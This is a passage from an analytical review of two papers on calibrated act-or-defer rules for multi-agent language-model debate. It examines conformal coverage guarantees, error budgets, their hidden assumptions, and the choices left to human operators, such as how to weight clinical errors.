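The higher accuracy comes from acting on fewer cases, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The more interesting result is that the procedure flagged 81.9% of the cases in which the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. There were 586 such cases, including 469 of the 1,963 MMLU-Pro questions on which the agents first disagreed. In the other cases, they agreed from the start. The procedure can flag these mistakes because agents that agree on an answer may still assign some probability to the alternatives.

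That figure overstates the procedure's usefulness, because it also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 correct unanimous answers. A reviewer would therefore see more than two right answers for every wrong one. In law, it flagged nearly every answer, right or wrong, and left an average of seven options out of ten, which gives a reviewer little help. With law excluded, it flagged 76% of the wrong unanimous answers and 25% of the right ones. In mathematics, where the agents were surest, it missed 31 of the 35 wrong unanimous answers, which again shows the problem of shared error.

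A much simpler rule, deferring whenever the top pooled probability was below 95%, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend their method by citing the guarantee and the list of options that a reviewer receives.

With a stricter error target of 1%, the sets grew as the debates went on, often to nearly all ten options. Agents become surer in each round even when they are wrong, and they then give the right answer a probability close to zero. The sets can include that answer 99% of the time only if the cutoff is also close to zero, which lets in nearly every option. The guarantee still holds, but with sets this large the system hardly ever acts.

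### What 95% coverage allows

At 95% coverage, the set lacks the right answer in about 50 of 1,000 cases, but the guarantee doesn't specify which ones. Suppose the system acts on the 400 cases whose set has a single option and defers the other 600. If all 50 misses are among the 400, 12.5% of the system's actions are wrong. If all 50 are among the deferred cases, none of its actions is wrong, but reviewers get 50 lists that omit the right answer and may steer them away from it.

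In general, the share of wrong actions can be as high as the error target divided by the share of cases acted on:

| Share of cases acted on | Largest share of wrong actions with 95% coverage |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% |
| 40% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most cautious systems, the opposite of what a user would expect. The gap also appears in real results on LogiQA. The sets from the last round contained the right answer 96.2% of the time, but only 89.2% of the single answers the system acted on before that round were right. That 10.8% error rate was more than twice the 5% target, even though the procedure met its guarantee.

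The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of one system will usually lie between 90% and 98%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that acts at the first round that leaves a single option, because it applies only to a round chosen in advance. The sets in each of the four rounds can omit the right answer in a different 5% of cases, so up to 20% of cases could have a set without the right answer in some round, and the system may stop at that round. Setting the target at 1.25% per round would restore the guarantee for the whole debate, but that is close to the 1% target at which the sets became too large to use.

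### A budget for wrong actions

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, addresses some of these problems. Its method limits the share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong, and lets the system stop at any round.

After each round, the method reduces the debate to two numbers, the top pooled probability and its lead over the second. It then finds the most similar debates from the same round in a calibration set, using the nearest 128, 256 and 512 in turn, and calculates a cautious estimate of reliability from each group of k debates:

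L = share of them that were right − b − √( ln(12 / 0.03) / 2k )

The term b allows for differences between similar debates, and the last term allows for chance. The 12 comes from four rounds times three group sizes, and the 0.03 is the permitted risk that any of these estimates is too high. The allowance for chance is 15.3 points with 128 debates and 7.6 points with 512. The method uses whichever group gives the highest L.

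The user declares a budget for wrong actions, which has three parts:

budget = 3% + 2% + α

The 3% covers the risk that an estimate is too high, and the 2% covers information about the debate that the two numbers leave out. The system acts when L is at least 1 − α. Suppose 97% of the 512 nearest debates were right and b is 2 points, so L is 87.4%. With a budget of 20%, α is 15% and the system acts because L is above 85%. With a budget of 15%, α is 10% and L must be at least 90%, so the system debates for another round or, after the last one, defers.

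With these settings, the system can never act if the budget is below about 13%, because even a perfect record in 512 debates gives an L of only 92.4%. One could split a budget of 5% into 1%, 1% and 3% instead, but the system would then need nearly 4,000 similar debates, all of them right, before it could act.

#### What the budget achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the method with the same three models on six sets of questions. They argue that a fixed budget would be strict for a hard task and lax for an easy one, so they set each budget at 1.3 to 4.4 times the error rate of the final answers on the training data.

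| Questions | Error rate if the system always acts | Budget for wrong actions | Cases acted on | Accuracy of actions | Wrong actions, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| ARC (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |
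| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |

The actions were fairly accurate, but the error budgets guarantee almost nothing because a system that acted on every final answer would have stayed within all six. Wang and colleagues take the budgets for MuSR and GPQA as a sign of too little data for a useful guarantee, but the same objection applies to the other four. On BBH they also tried a budget of 15%, and the system acted on 75% of cases with 99% accuracy. That is a good result, but 15% is still nearly twice the error rate of always acting.

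They stress that the method used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the four sets where they consider it successful. This is partly because they chose each budget so that wrong actions would use at most a tenth of it on part of the training data.

Here too, a simple cutoff on the top probability, tuned to act on about the same share of cases, came within half a point of the method's accuracy on all four sets. The cutoff can also carry a guarantee. On MMLU-Pro, it led to wrong actions on 4.45% of roughly 4,150 test questions. If an operator fixed the cutoff first and then got that result on a fresh random sample, the true rate would be below about 5% with 95% confidence, compared with a budget of 38% for the same questions. Counting errors this way takes a second labelled sample and gives no estimate for any particular kind of debate, which the local method tries to provide. But for an overall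 limit on wrong actions, the more elaborate method seems to add little.

#### What the budget assumes

The local method also relies on assumptions that conformal prediction doesn't need, including that b is large enough. Wang and colleagues checked this by doubling b, which reduced the share of cases acted on by only 1 to 3 percentage points and left accuracy unchanged.

The other condition is that the two numbers lose little information about the debate. Suppose that in 80% of debates with a certain pair of numbers, the agents agreed from the start, and these debates reach the right answer 98% of the time. In the other 20%, some agents persuaded the rest, and these debates reach the right answer 80% of the time. The average is 94.4%, which overstates the reliability of the second group by 14 points, far more than the 2% in the budget. Read literally, the condition is even stricter, because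 it must hold for every possible record of a debate. A full record nearly always identifies the question, and the answer to a given question is either right or wrong, so any wrong answer on which the system is ready to act breaks the condition.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can detect a bad summary of the debate but can't prove that a summary is good enough. Any probability that an assumption fails adds to the limit on wrong actions.

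### When the guarantees stop applying

Both methods assume that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A random split of one collection satisfies this assumption, but calibrating on one year's exam and testing on the next may not.

Many ordinary changes break the coverage guarantee. Suppose a provider updates a model and the agents become more confident. In a difficult case, the right answer's pooled probability might fall from 0.20 to 0.10, below the old cutoff of 0.18, so the set loses the right answer even though the questions are the same. A new prompt, a different team of agents or an extra round can have the same effect. An adversary could reduce coverage to zero by sending only questions on which the agents are confidently wrong.

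Like the bound on drift, the coverage guarantee is an average across patients, so even without drift, coverage can be much lower for patients with rare conditions. Calibrating each group separately solves this if the operator knows the groups in advance and has enough labelled cases in each.

An operator can recalibrate the cutoff on recent cases, but once the system is in use, people learn the right answer mainly for the cases it deferred, which are the difficult ones. Recalibrating on those alone would give a misleading cutoff, so reviewers also have to check a random sample of the cases on which the system acted.

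Open-ended tasks pose a separate difficulty because they have no list of options. Wang and colleagues suggest having the agents generate candidate answers and then filtering them with conformal prediction. The filter can't add answers, so if the right one is among the candidates for only 90% of questions, no cutoff can give 95% coverage. More samples may help when the answer is a short fact. But a discharge letter or a change to a program has many acceptable versions, and someone has to decide which ones count as right for every calibration case. A doctor given a set of twelve acceptable letters would also learn little about whether to send the first.

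### What a bound leaves to people

Both papers count every wrong answer as one error. A hospital system could therefore stay within a 5% error limit even if all its errors were sending home patients with brain haemorrhages rather than ordering unnecessary scans. People have to decide which errors count and how much. They could set a separate, lower limit for dangerous errors, but when those errors are rare, it takes many labelled cases to show that a system stays within the limit.

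The cost rule requires a similar choice about whose losses to count. A clinic pays for the review, while the patient bears most of the harm from a mistake. If the clinic counts only its own expected loss of $1,000, a $20 review gives a cutoff of 2%. If the harm to the patient is worth $100,000, the cutoff should be about 0.02%. An uncertainty score can't determine whose losses belong in E, and the operator who chooses the cutoff has a stake in the answer.

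Averaging also gives a lone dissenter less weight as the team grows, which few people would choose deliberately. Suppose one of three agents gives haemorrhage a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.01. The average is 0.32, which is above the cutoff of 0.18, so haemorrhage stays in the set and the system defers. If one of ten agents gives it 0.95 and the other nine give it 0.01, the average is 0.10 and haemorrhage drops out. If the only diagnosis left is harmless, the system acts on it, even though the dissenter may have been the only agent to use the relevant line in the patient's notes.

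A hospital could add a rule that stops the system from acting whenever any agent assigns a dangerous diagnosis a probability above 50%. Because the rule only makes the system act less often, it can't increase the number of wrong actions, and a valid limit on wrong actions as a share of all cases would still hold. The rule would require more reviews, many of them for false alarms. The hospital would have to decide which diagnoses count as dangerous and how many false alarms its staff can handle before they stop taking them seriously.
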